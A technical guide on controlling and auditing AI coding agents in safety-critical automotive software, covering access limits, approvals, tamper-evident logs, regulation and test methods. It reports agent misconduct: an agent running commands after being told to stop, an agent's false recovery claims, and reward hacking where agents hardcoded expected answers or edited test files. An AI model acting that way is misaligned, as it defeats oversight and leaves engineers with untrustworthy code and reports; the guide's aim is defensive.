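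For the engine-speed check, the limits could look like this:

| Item | Agent's access |
|---|---|
| The file containing ValidateEngineParameters | Read and change |
| Neighbouring functions, requirements and diagram | Read only |
| Development tests | Read and run |
| Acceptance tests | None; the official build runs them |
| Compiler settings and MISRA rules | Read only |
| Test bench with a real engine | None |
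| Signing keys and release server | None |

Protecting a file delays work when the file is wrong. For example, an agent that detects the conflict over the temperature check has to stop until an engineer resolves it.

### Approval for actions that cannot be undone

Many agents ask a person before running a command, but people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. That figure alone proves little because most commands are harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

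The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product. But Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 it let through, so adding routine human approval would have helped very little. For a safety-critical project, it is better to make dangerous actions impossible than to rely on either check.

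Approval is still useful for the few risky actions that the agent needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several governments, recommends it where "the cost of error is high", such as when deleting critical records (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). In an embedded project, approval is also useful before the agent writes to a chip's one-time programmable memory, because nobody can erase it.

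An approval request must also make clear what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests show whether an action can be undone. Asking users to approve whole plans may also help, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests. Requiring approval delays work, because an agent running overnight may wait until morning for an answer.

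### Stopping the agent and restoring the previous state

Typing "stop" into the chat does not reliably stop an agent. Crane cites a case in which a Cursor agent acknowledged an instruction to run nothing and then ran more commands. The stop control should shut down the whole workspace from outside, including any programs the agent has started, and cancel the agent's credentials.

To undo the damage, the team needs a snapshot of the workspace from before the session and backups that the agent's credentials cannot delete. It should practise restoring them, because the agent's statements about recovery can be wrong, as SaaStr discovered. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) began waiting 48 hours before carrying out volume deletions requested through its programming interface. The team should also keep the record of the agent's actions outside the workspace, because restoring the snapshot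 could otherwise erase it.

Snapshots take up storage, and restoring one discards any good work done since. A snapshot also can't repair a damaged circuit board or undo an injury, so the agent should have no direct control of physical equipment.

### A local or a hosted model

A sandbox does not keep source code confidential if the model runs on the provider's computers. According to Anthropic's documentation, prompts and the files Claude reads go to the provider with or without isolation. A company with confidential customer specifications has to rely on its contract with the provider or run a model locally, which is also the only way for the agent to work with no outside connection.

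A local model also does not change without the company's knowledge. When Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 through a general name for DeepSeek's current model, some replies carried the identifier of a newer version, so the model may have changed during the experiment or shortly afterwards. But a local model gets no improvements, including better resistance to hidden instructions, until the company installs and tests a new version.

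Hosted models are usually more capable than local ones, because the strongest models are available only from their providers. The gap depends on the task, though. In Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, invented package names about as often as the commercial models did. But it is far too large for an ordinary workstation, and a smaller model may do worse. Raj and Sahu tested local coding models on 300 prompts and found at least one suspect package name in 24% of runs. Their detector also counted lookalike names, so this figure is not directly comparable with Churilov's.

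For most code that is allowed to leave the company, a hosted model is probably the better choice, since a weaker local model leaves more errors for engineers to find. Teams on confidential projects may have to accept that extra work. A local agent still needs the other limits, because it can also follow hidden instructions or delete the wrong files.

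## What an audit log must record

An audit log is a protected record of who or what did each step of the work, kept so that others can check the work later. Teams that write code by hand already have much of this in version control and review records, and they can ask a colleague about the rest. When a model writes the code, the session is lost unless someone saves it, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time an investigator has questions. The log must therefore record whatever people may later need to know about how the code was produced.

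### From questions to fields

A team can design the log by listing the questions an assessor or accident investigator would ask and giving each question its own fields. In the example below, a coding agent drafted ValidateEngineParameters and an engineer approved each change. The team had already decided that the temperature check runs even if the speed is invalid. All names and numbers in the last column are fictional.

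| Question | Fields | Record for the engine-speed function |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Change number, file, function, lines, integrity level | Change 4127, engine_check.c, ValidateEngineParameters, lines 41 to 68, ASIL D |
| Which requirement called for it? | Number, version and exact text | ENG-112 version 3: speed from 800 to 6000 rpm. ENG-115 version 2: protective measures above 110 °C, whether or not the speed is valid |
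| Which model wrote it? | Model requested, model named in the reply, settings, agent version | Requested M-2026-09, reply named M-2026-09, high reasoning effort, agent 4.1 |
| What did the model read? | Full prompt, fingerprint of every file | Prompt template 12, both requirements, diagram version 5, two neighbouring functions |
| What did the agent run? | Commands and results, network requests, packages | Two compilations, two test runs, one static analysis, no network requests, no new packages |
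| What did the model write? | Complete output of every attempt | Attempts 1 and 2, both archived |
| Which checks failed before one passed? | Every result, with the version of the test | Attempt 1 rejected 800 rpm and failed. Attempt 2 passed at 799, 800, 6000 and 6001 rpm, at 90 and 120 °C, and with a temperature that was "not a number" |
| What did people change? | Difference between the model's output and the merged code | Engineer E-17 renamed a variable and removed an unrequested message |
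| Who approved it? | Person, role, time, exact version approved | E-17 accepted the draft on 14 October 2026 at 10:42. Reviewer E-31 approved the edited version on 15 October at 09:15 |
| Where did it go? | Build, acceptance results, releases | Build 2093, all acceptance tests passed, release 5.2 |

An audit log should include failed attempts, which teams are probably most tempted to leave out because the finished code passes. Code that passed on the fortieth attempt may be tuned to the visible tests, so its pass is weaker evidence that the code is correct than a pass on the second attempt would be.

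The log must record both the model name the team requested and the model name in the reply, because the two can differ. It must record the text of each requirement as well as its number, because someone may later reword ENG-115 without changing its number.

The log must also record the full prompt because, as Seres warns, an agent can overlook safety requirements in a very long context. An investigator can then see whether the temperature rule appeared near the top or on page 300 of a specification. If someone later discovers hidden instructions in a supplier's document, the list of files shows in which sessions the agent read it.

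In practice, each event gets its own entry as it happens, and the change number links the entries. The agent should not write these entries itself, because agents sometimes make false statements, as SaaStr's agent did. The sandbox can record commands and file access, a gateway between the agent and the model can record prompts and replies, and the build server can record test results.

The need for an audit log affects how engineers connect to the model. DoD advises against using a chatbot in a browser because it leaves no traceable record, and warns that plug-ins for code editors offer limited visibility. It considers API connections well suited to work that needs an audit, because they let a team log prompts.

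If the logging service fails, the coding agent should stop. It can wait without endangering anyone, unlike a brake controller, which has to keep working when its log is full.

### Why the log needs the output itself

A team often can't recreate a hosted model's output later, because the same request can produce a different answer and the model may no longer be available. A car sold in 2027 could still be on the road in 2045, long after the provider has retired the model that wrote part of its software.

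The team has to archive the output of every attempt, along with the prompt and later edits. NASA has a similar requirement for the input, output and modifications of any code generator. DoD acknowledges that outputs vary between runs but still wants teams to store prompts, so that reviewers can trace design decisions and check prompts against policy. A team that runs its model locally can archive the model too, but would also need to preserve the software and hardware that run it.

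Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is no more reliable than a model's other explanations of its code, so an investigator should not assume it gives the real reason for the code. Some providers also return only a summary of it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

The model's reasoning text can still help engineers decide what to examine. If the reasoning for attempt 1 includes the claim that "from 800 to 6000" excludes 800, they know to check that wording. But the log should label the text as model output and keep it out of any justification field. The justification for the engine-speed code is the requirement, the test results and the review.

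### Protecting the log

Someone may want to alter the log after an accident, so the team should keep it on append-only storage, where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. Only the logging service should be able to write to it, and its administrators should not work on the project. An administrator with enough access might still replace the whole log, so the team also needs a way to detect changes.

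A hash chain provides one. Each record gets a cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint that also pins approved packages, but here the fingerprint depends on the previous one as well as on the new record. If R_n is record n and H_n is its fingerprint, then:

H_n = hash(H_(n−1), R_n)

In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each letter has the value of its position in the alphabet, from 1 for A to 26 for Z. To get a record's fingerprint, we add up its letters, add seven times the previous fingerprint, and keep the last three digits. The first record has no predecessor, so its fingerprint is just the sum of its letters.

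Suppose a reviewer approves a function that failed a test, so the log contains the records WROTE, FAILED and APPROVED. Someone later changes FAILED to PASSED.

| Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. WROTE (81) | 81 | 81 |
| 2. FAILED (37), later PASSED (64) | 7 × 81 + 37 = 604 | 7 × 81 + 64 = 631 |
| 3. APPROVED (97) | 7 × 604 + 97 = 4325, so 325 | 7 × 631 + 97 = 4514, so 514 |

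If the person changes only the word, record 2 no longer matches its stored fingerprint of 604. If they also replace 604 with 631, record 3 should have the fingerprint 514, but the log still contains 325. They can replace 325 with 514 too, which makes the whole chain consistent again.

Only someone who kept the original final fingerprint, 325, can now detect the edit. The logging service should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a party the company does not control, such as the assessor or an independent timestamping service. If it sends one only once a day, someone could still alter or remove that day's entries without detection.

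The toy function is insecure because many words have the same sum. A real log would use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

A hash chain can't reveal an entry that was false when written or an event that nobody logged. To find gaps, the team can check that every merged change has a log entry and compare the number of logged requests with the usage on the model provider's bill.

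### Marking AI-written code

Engineers reading the code need a way to find the matching log entries. Several kinds of mark can help them do this, and each kind connects different things.

| Mark | What it connects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a commit, a saved set of changes in version control | A set of changes to a model and a log entry | Covers the whole commit, even if a person wrote half of it |
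| Comment in the code | A visible block of code to a tool | Stays in place when someone rewrites the code below it |
| Line-level attribution | Each line to the person or model that wrote it | No clear answer for a line that a model wrote and a person half rewrote |
| Signed build record | A finished program to the exact source code and build process | Does not show who or what wrote the source |
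| Software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product | A product to its packages | Usually too coarse to identify a function |

Commit labels are the easiest to adopt, and some coding agents add one by default. The version-control system Git can also show which commit last changed each line, but if someone reformats a file, Git attributes every altered line to the reformatting commit. More precise attribution needs an extra tool that records which lines the agent inserted and stores that record with the commit.

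SLSA, a framework maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation, covers build records that the build server signs. Each record states what the server built and from which source, and developers do not have to remember to add anything. DoD lists SLSA among the frameworks a team can adopt before introducing generated code.

The two main software bill of materials (SBOM) formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe AI models, mainly those that are part of a product. If a coding model is listed there without explanation, a customer might think it runs in the product, so the entry should state that the model was only a development tool.

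DoD's guidance combines most of these marks. It calls for a record of the prompt, the model and the version of the output for each commit or build. It also recommends adding comments such as "Generated by GitHub Copilot" to the code, recording model use and prompt history in the SBOM or a similar list for machine learning, and keeping reusable prompts in version control. It compares this record-keeping with model-based engineering, where teams already document the code that tools such as Simulink generate.

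DoD also wants an automatic check that warns about or blocks AI-generated code that lacks a tag or a review. Such a check can't reliably recognise generated code by its appearance. It works if the coding tool adds the tag, or if every commit must declare whether a model contributed. A developer who pastes code from a browser can still make a false declaration.

The guidance is undated, marked as a draft, and leaves fully autonomous agents to a later document. It also bars generative AI from writing safety-critical logic, so its advice on records is for other software. A team that does let a model write safety-critical logic can still use the advice, and has more reason to follow it.

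Most teams will probably do best with a signed build record and a commit label that contains the change number and is added automatically by the agent's own account. Together, these connect a function to its log entries and to the products that contain it. If a model wrote any line of a function, the team should treat the whole function as AI-written, because missing a faulty function is worse than checking a sound one.

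### Log formats and the ISO/IEC standard

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has conventions for recording calls to AI models. They include separate fields for the model requested and the model that replied. They leave out the text of prompts and replies by default, partly because it can contain sensitive data, so a team that wants the text in its log has to turn on that recording. The conventions still had development status in 2025, so field names could change. A log that must remain readable for decades should therefore include a description of its fields.

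An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is also in preparation. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), went to a vote between November 2025 and February 2026. It describes a log entry as a combination of parts such as the time, source, event type, content and severity. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final-draft stage. The listing for the European edition gives June 2027 as the publication date.

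A companion European draft, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage in June. According to the German technology association VDE, it refers to the ISO/IEC draft and covers choosing which events to log and monitoring products after sale.

Much of the ISO/IEC draft concerns AI systems in operation, with logging triggers such as unusual inputs or a gradual change in a model's behaviour. A team can borrow from the draft for a coding agent, since an agent at work is also a system in operation. The draft requires documentation of why the system logs the events it does, how accurate the timestamps are and what happens when the log runs out of memory.

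Timestamps need particular care because the sandbox, gateway and build server may have different clocks. If the build server's clock is two minutes slow, a test can appear to have passed before the model wrote the code. The draft recommends that the order of entries match the order of events where technically feasible.

### Tracing a model's fault after release

Suppose that a year after release 5.2, the team learns that model M-2026-09 often mishandles boundary values, for example by writing "less than" where the requirement calls for "less than or equal to". Of the product's 12,000 functions, 2,900 compare a value with a limit. The team searches the log and finds that this model version wrote or changed 310 of those 2,900. If each function takes 20 minutes to check, checking the 310 takes about 103 hours, compared with 967 hours for all 2,900.

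When a model version turns out to be faulty, the team can pick out the functions it wrote only if the log contains the exact version from each reply. If the log contains only a general name such as "latest", the team has to check every function the model wrote while the faulty version might have been in use.

Engineers have since rewritten some of the 310 functions. Those functions may be correct in the current source code, but cars with an older release still run the old versions. The signed build records show which releases contain the old versions, and the manufacturer's records show which cars have those releases.

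The team also needs to search for tests the model wrote, since they may contain the same boundary error, and a faulty function written by a person could then pass them. It needs to search other codebases for close matches too, because engineers may have copied a function into another project.

ValidateEngineParameters is on the list. Its record shows that attempt 1 made this kind of mistake at 800 rpm and that a test caught it. The merged version passed at all four speeds. But the temperature tests used only 90 and 120 °C. The requirement calls for protective measures *above* 110 °C, so code that also triggers them at exactly 110 would have passed every test in the record. An engineer can now add a test at 110 °C. A mistake there would only start engine protection slightly early, but the same gap in another function's tests could be dangerous.

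The team can also use the failed attempts to estimate how many mistakes its tests missed. Suppose 24 of the 310 functions failed a boundary test on the first attempt, and the team knows from planting faults that its tests catch 80% of boundary errors. Then about 30 first drafts were probably faulty (24 / 0.8), and about six of those passed the tests. This estimate assumes that the model's own mistakes are as easy to catch as the planted ones.

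A team that counts such failures for each model version might notice the problem long before a customer does. DoD suggests similar measures, including the defect rate of generated code and how much developers edit the code by hand after each suggestion.

### Retention, storage and sensitive data

The team should keep the log for as long as any product containing the code is in use, and then until the deadline for legal claims has passed, because faults can appear late. For comparison, EU law requires medical device makers to keep technical documentation for at least 10 years after the last device goes on the market, or at least 15 years for implants.

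Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, even though an agent often resends the conversation so far with each new request. At about four bytes per token (a fragment of text that a model processes), a session of 200 requests averaging 100,000 tokens each produces an 80-megabyte log. Logs for 20,000 sessions would take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Most of the text is repeated, so storing each distinct piece once would take much less space. Keeping the logs readable for 20 years is harder, because the team also has to preserve the file formats and the software that verifies the hash chain.

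The log also contains personal data, since it shows when engineers worked and what mistakes they made. In Europe, the company therefore needs a lawful reason to keep the log and must justify how long it keeps it. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls the Act's six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That minimum applies only to high-risk systems, so a company that keeps a coding log for 20 years needs its own justification, which product safety may well provide.

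The team can identify people in the log by codes such as E-17 and keep their names in a separate list with stricter access. The log can't be fully anonymous, because an assessor has to be able to confirm that the reviewer did not write the code. Managers should not use the log to rate engineers, because engineers who expect this will have a reason to use tools that the company does not log.

An audit log can also expose secrets. A log that copies every file an agent reads would have copied the access token that the agent at PocketOS found. The logging service should filter out passwords and keys before it writes an entry. If one gets through, the team should revoke it immediately, because nobody can delete it from append-only storage.

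Some content may still have to be deleted, for example when a customer contract ends. The logging service can encrypt each project's or person's data with a separate key. Destroying every copy of a key makes the content encrypted with it unreadable. The hash chain remains valid if it covers the encrypted text.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act's rules on logs apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the text and current start dates). The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and so must organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*).

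These duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

An AI system is high-risk under Annex I only if it is itself a regulated product or a "safety component" of one, and the product requires a third-party safety assessment. In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component "is, or is intended to be, part of a product". On this reading, a coding tool is not a safety component, because it stays with the developer organisation and only the code it wrote goes into the car.

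The legal definition of a safety component begins with a component of a product or of an AI system, and a coding model that only helped to make the product is hard to describe that way. The argument for counting it as one is that, under the 2026 regulation, an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a coding model's mistake could do that. The Commission's draft adds that a system can be high-risk even if a company supplies it as a remote service. An agent that stays connected to a machine and rewrites the machine's control code during operation would be a different case.

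The rules also vary by industry. For AI in medical devices, Articles 12, 19 and 26 can apply directly. Cars and aircraft fall under a separate part of Annex I, where the Act leaves detailed requirements to each industry's laws. So the logging articles would not apply directly to the car with the engine-speed function, even if it contained a high-risk AI system. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same part of Annex I, and the Commission must add matching requirements, including one on keeping logs, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

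Article 50(2) separately requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. It is unclear from the wording whether source code counts as text. Even if it does, a mark that only identifies code as AI-generated would not show which model version wrote it or which requirement it was meant to meet.

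## Checking generated code with analysis, tests and proof

An audit log can show that a function passed every check, but the value of a pass depends on which mistakes the check can find. The engine-speed function is small enough that we can try each method on the same mistake. In C, the correct comparison is `rpm >= 800 && rpm <= 6000`, where `&&` means "and" and the speed is a whole number. If a model gets the lower limit wrong and writes `rpm > 800` instead, the function rejects a speed of exactly 800.

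### Coding rules and deeper static analysis

A coding-rule checker compares code with a list of risky constructs, such as those MISRA warns against. It takes seconds and gives the same answer every time, so it makes sense to run it first. But it passes both versions of the comparison, because both comply with the rules.

Deeper static analysis follows values through the program. Suppose a neighbouring function calculates engine speed by dividing a constant by the time between two sensor pulses. The analysis works out which values that time can take on every path to the division, and warns if zero is one of them. It can in the same way find overflows and writes past the end of an array. Some tools also look for data that parallel tasks share without protection. Such a tool could find that the sample implementation marks its result as valid before it has finished checking.

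These tools have to trade missed errors against false alarms. A tool designed to catch every division by zero must warn whenever it cannot rule out a zero divisor, so it will warn about many harmless lines. A tool with few false alarms will miss some real errors. Both kinds check for errors that would be wrong in almost any program. They can't find the mistake at 800 unless an engineer supplies the requirement in a form they can use, which is where formal verification starts.

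### Tests based on the requirements

A requirement-based test compares the code's behaviour with the requirement. The engineer chooses the inputs and works out the expected results before looking at the code. For the speed limits, the obvious inputs are 799, 800, 6000 and 6001, and the test at 800 exposes the mistake. A test at 7000 rpm and 120 °C is also worthwhile because the function should report both faults. The sample implementation would fail this test because it stops after the speed fault.

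Tests based on written requirements cannot find a missing requirement. Suppose the speed sensor freezes at 3000 rpm while the engine accelerates to 6500. The function receives 3000 and reports a valid speed, as its requirements specify. Every test passes because no requirement mentions frozen readings.

A better version of the function would not solve this, because it receives one reading at a time and a frozen 3000 looks the same as a real one. Engineers are more likely to find the gap through hazard analysis, or by making the sensor fail on a test bench and watching the whole system. They then need a new requirement, for example that the software report a fault if the reading stays exactly the same for a second, since the speed of a running engine normally fluctuates a little.

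### Structural coverage and MC/DC

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. For Level C software, DO-178C requires statement coverage, which means the tests run every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, which means every decision comes out both true and false. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which ISO 26262 highly recommends for ASIL D.

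A decision is a complete true-or-false expression, and a condition is one of its parts, such as `rpm >= 800`. Under MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. Three speeds are enough to show this for the range check.

| Speed | At least 800? | At most 6000? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 799 | No | Yes | Reject |
| 3000 | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| 6001 | Yes | No | Reject |

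Changing the input from 799 to 3000 changes only the first condition, and the outcome changes with it. Going from 3000 to 6001 changes only the second condition and also changes the outcome. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

If the model writes `rpm > 800`, every entry in the table stays the same. The tests pass with full MC/DC coverage, although the function wrongly rejects 800.

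Coverage can't reveal missing code either. Three tests can run both checks in the sample implementation: one with only the speed out of range, one with only the temperature too high, and one with both normal. None of them shows that the function skips the temperature check after a speed fault.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If the requirement-based tests never reach a line, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody requested. This check is useful for model-written code because models sometimes add features that weren't requested. But if a model writes extra tests from the code to raise coverage, those tests will run the unrequested lines too, and low coverage will no longer reveal them.

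### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how many deliberately planted faults a program's tests find. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught that change. The mutation score is the share of catchable changes that the tests catch.

| Change to the correct code | Tests at 799, 3000, 6001 | Tests at 799, 800, 6000, 6001 |
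|---|---|---|
| "At least 800" becomes "more than 800" | Missed | Caught |
| "At most 6000" becomes "less than 6000" | Missed | Caught |
| "And" becomes "or" | Caught | Caught |
| 800 becomes 700 | Caught | Caught |
| The upper limit disappears | Caught | Caught |
| "At least 800" becomes "more than 799" | Cannot be caught | Cannot be caught |

The first set of tests scores 60% and the second 100%, although both satisfy MC/DC. The last change does not count toward the scores because it makes no difference for whole numbers. Someone often has to identify such changes by hand. Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing time. Running a one-minute test suite on 10,000 changed copies of the code takes almost a week on one machine.

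Even a perfect score doesn't show that the expected results are right, because the code and its tests can share a mistake. Suppose the code wrongly rejects 800 and the test expects it to. When the tool changes "more than" to "at least", the function accepts 800, the test fails, and the tool counts the change as caught.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

Common-cause errors are likely when one model writes both the code and its tests. For example, if a model misreads the requirements for 10 out of 1,000 functions and separately written tests catch 80% of those errors, 2 faulty functions get through. If the model also writes the tests and repeats the misreading every time, all 10 get through.

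*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how writing code first affects the tests a model writes. Five models wrote Python functions for three public benchmarks, and the researchers kept faulty ones whose faults were fairly hard to find. The same models then wrote tests. These detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same session, after the faulty code, and about 25% when it wrote them in a new session with only the task description.

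Line coverage was between 95% and 99% in both cases, so a team that relied on coverage would not have noticed the difference. The number of tests did not explain the difference. Tests written from the description did better even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour less, which suggests that they did better because their expected results were more often correct.

Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not close the gap. Adding the task description to the code improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code. Even deliberately vague descriptions led to better tests than the code did.

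The five models included small, cheap ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the choice of hard faults lowered both detection rates. Stronger models may do much better. But the gap appeared in all five models, and *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found the same tendency. When models worked from buggy code, only about 3% of the tests they wrote exposed the bug. (That figure counts tests rather than faults, so it isn't comparable with the 14%.)

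For the engine-speed function, a person should write the acceptance tests from the requirement. If a model helps, it should work in a new session that doesn't include the code. This prevents the code from influencing the tests, but a model that took "from 800" to exclude 800 when writing the code may well do the same when writing the tests. The same risk applies to a separate checking tool, such as the one at AUMOVIO, if it runs on a related model.

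### Whether different authors make different mistakes

Checking generated code with a different model resembles N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. That method works best if the versions fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more. A version failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

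Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision.

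In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents. They combined five agent tools with various models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and three programming languages. Of 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the versions | Students | Coding agents |
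| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |

The agents did better than the students, but their failures also coincided far too often. The missile specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen solutions to it in training. The most common shared fault was in calculating the smallest circle that contains three points. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. This mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agent tools.

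Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Much of that difference comes from one version that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single versions would have averaged about 173. Voting is good at removing one author's unusual mistake, but it handles common mistakes poorly. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times because the versions with the shared fault outvoted the correct one.

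*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 12 models, 224 contest problems and five languages. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases such as the largest and smallest permitted values, where a range check is most likely to be wrong.

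The evidence on whether better models make more varied mistakes is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. The second study did not test whole programs, which may explain the difference. It also found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Whether two models come from different companies is therefore a poor guide to whether their errors differ, and a team should choose a second model by comparing its errors with the first model's on the team's own tasks.

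### Code written to pass the tests

An agent can also produce code that passes the tests without meeting the requirement. If the function fails the overheating test at 120 °C, the agent could add a line that reports overheating at exactly 120 °C. The test then passes, but the engine has no protection at 121 °C. Researchers call this reward hacking because the agent achieves the measured goal instead of the intended one.

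*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming problems in an environment where agents could easily write the expected answers directly into their code or edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both did so explicitly in some cases, and Google's Gemini CLI also behaved in ways the researchers considered misaligned.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the problem on 30 larger tasks, ranging from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating system kernel. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would, and the benchmark reports the gap between the two pass rates. The agents had fairly similar pass rates on the visible tests, but the gap varied. A gap does not prove that an agent cheated, since an honest attempt can also fail when features interact, but the code is unfit for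 use in either case.

The usual remedy is to hide the acceptance tests from the agent. A hidden test at 115 °C would expose the special case for 120 °C. Random values are better still, because the agent has no fixed number to write a special case for. But hidden tests can only catch faults that their cases trigger. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests did little to help detect reward hacking, while a language model that read the code was highly effective in clear cases.

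That result is less damaging for a safety-critical team than it may seem, because the team mainly needs to reject wrong code, whatever the reason for the error. Hidden tests do this whenever they include an input on which the code fails. A model that reads the code can also help by spotting a suspicious special case that no test reaches. It can't replace the tests, and it may misread the requirements in the same way as the code's author.

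### A pipeline for cruise control

Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, combined several of these checks. Their pipeline wrote an adaptive cruise control function in C++ using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model that ran on the researchers' own computer. The user supplied the inputs, outputs and required behaviour. The pipeline then checked the code in order:

- The main function had the expected name and place.
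- The code compiled.
- A static analysis tool, cppcheck, found no breaches, including of MISRA rules.
- The code passed its unit tests, which check a function by itself.
- The function controlled a car properly in the CARLA driving simulator.

When the code failed a check, the model tried again. The pipeline withheld the details of failed unit tests so that the model could not tailor the code to them. The pipeline also randomly varied the behaviour of the car in front.

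Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass all the checks before simulation. Unit tests took the most attempts, at eight, and static analysis took 4.3. In the simulator, all three generated functions kept the car about 10 metres behind the one in front and kept braking below the limit of 5 m/s².

Withholding the details was a sensible precaution, but a team would still want new tests for the final version, as with the Chalmers pipeline. Three runs of one common function with a small, older model are also weak evidence of how often the method would succeed elsewhere.

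The requirements need checking as carefully as the results. Kirchner and Knoll took from the cruise control standard a rule that the gap must be at least the larger of a fixed minimum and a minimum time multiplied by the car's speed. They then set a nominal distance of 10 metres. If the minimum time is one second, 10 metres satisfies the rule only up to 36 km/h. A function that keeps to 10 metres can therefore pass every test of that requirement and still follow much too closely on a motorway. Kirchner and Knoll left mathematical proof to future work.

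### What failure-free hours can show

Passing tests for a long time is also weaker evidence than it seems, because no team can realistically run the three billion failure-free hours needed to show a failure rate below one per billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish such low rates for ordinary or multi-version software.

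Using two versions of a program does not reduce the testing needed to show that the pair fails less than once in a billion hours. The team still has to run the pair for about three billion hours. Showing that each version fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours per version, which 100 test rigs can complete in about four months, but testing the versions separately does not measure how often they fail together. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. If just 1% of one version's failures coincide with a failure of the other, the chance is one in ten million, a thousand times higher.

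Running without failures is limited evidence of reliability, even for the near future. Suppose a team has no other information about a system and starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is T/(T + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one.

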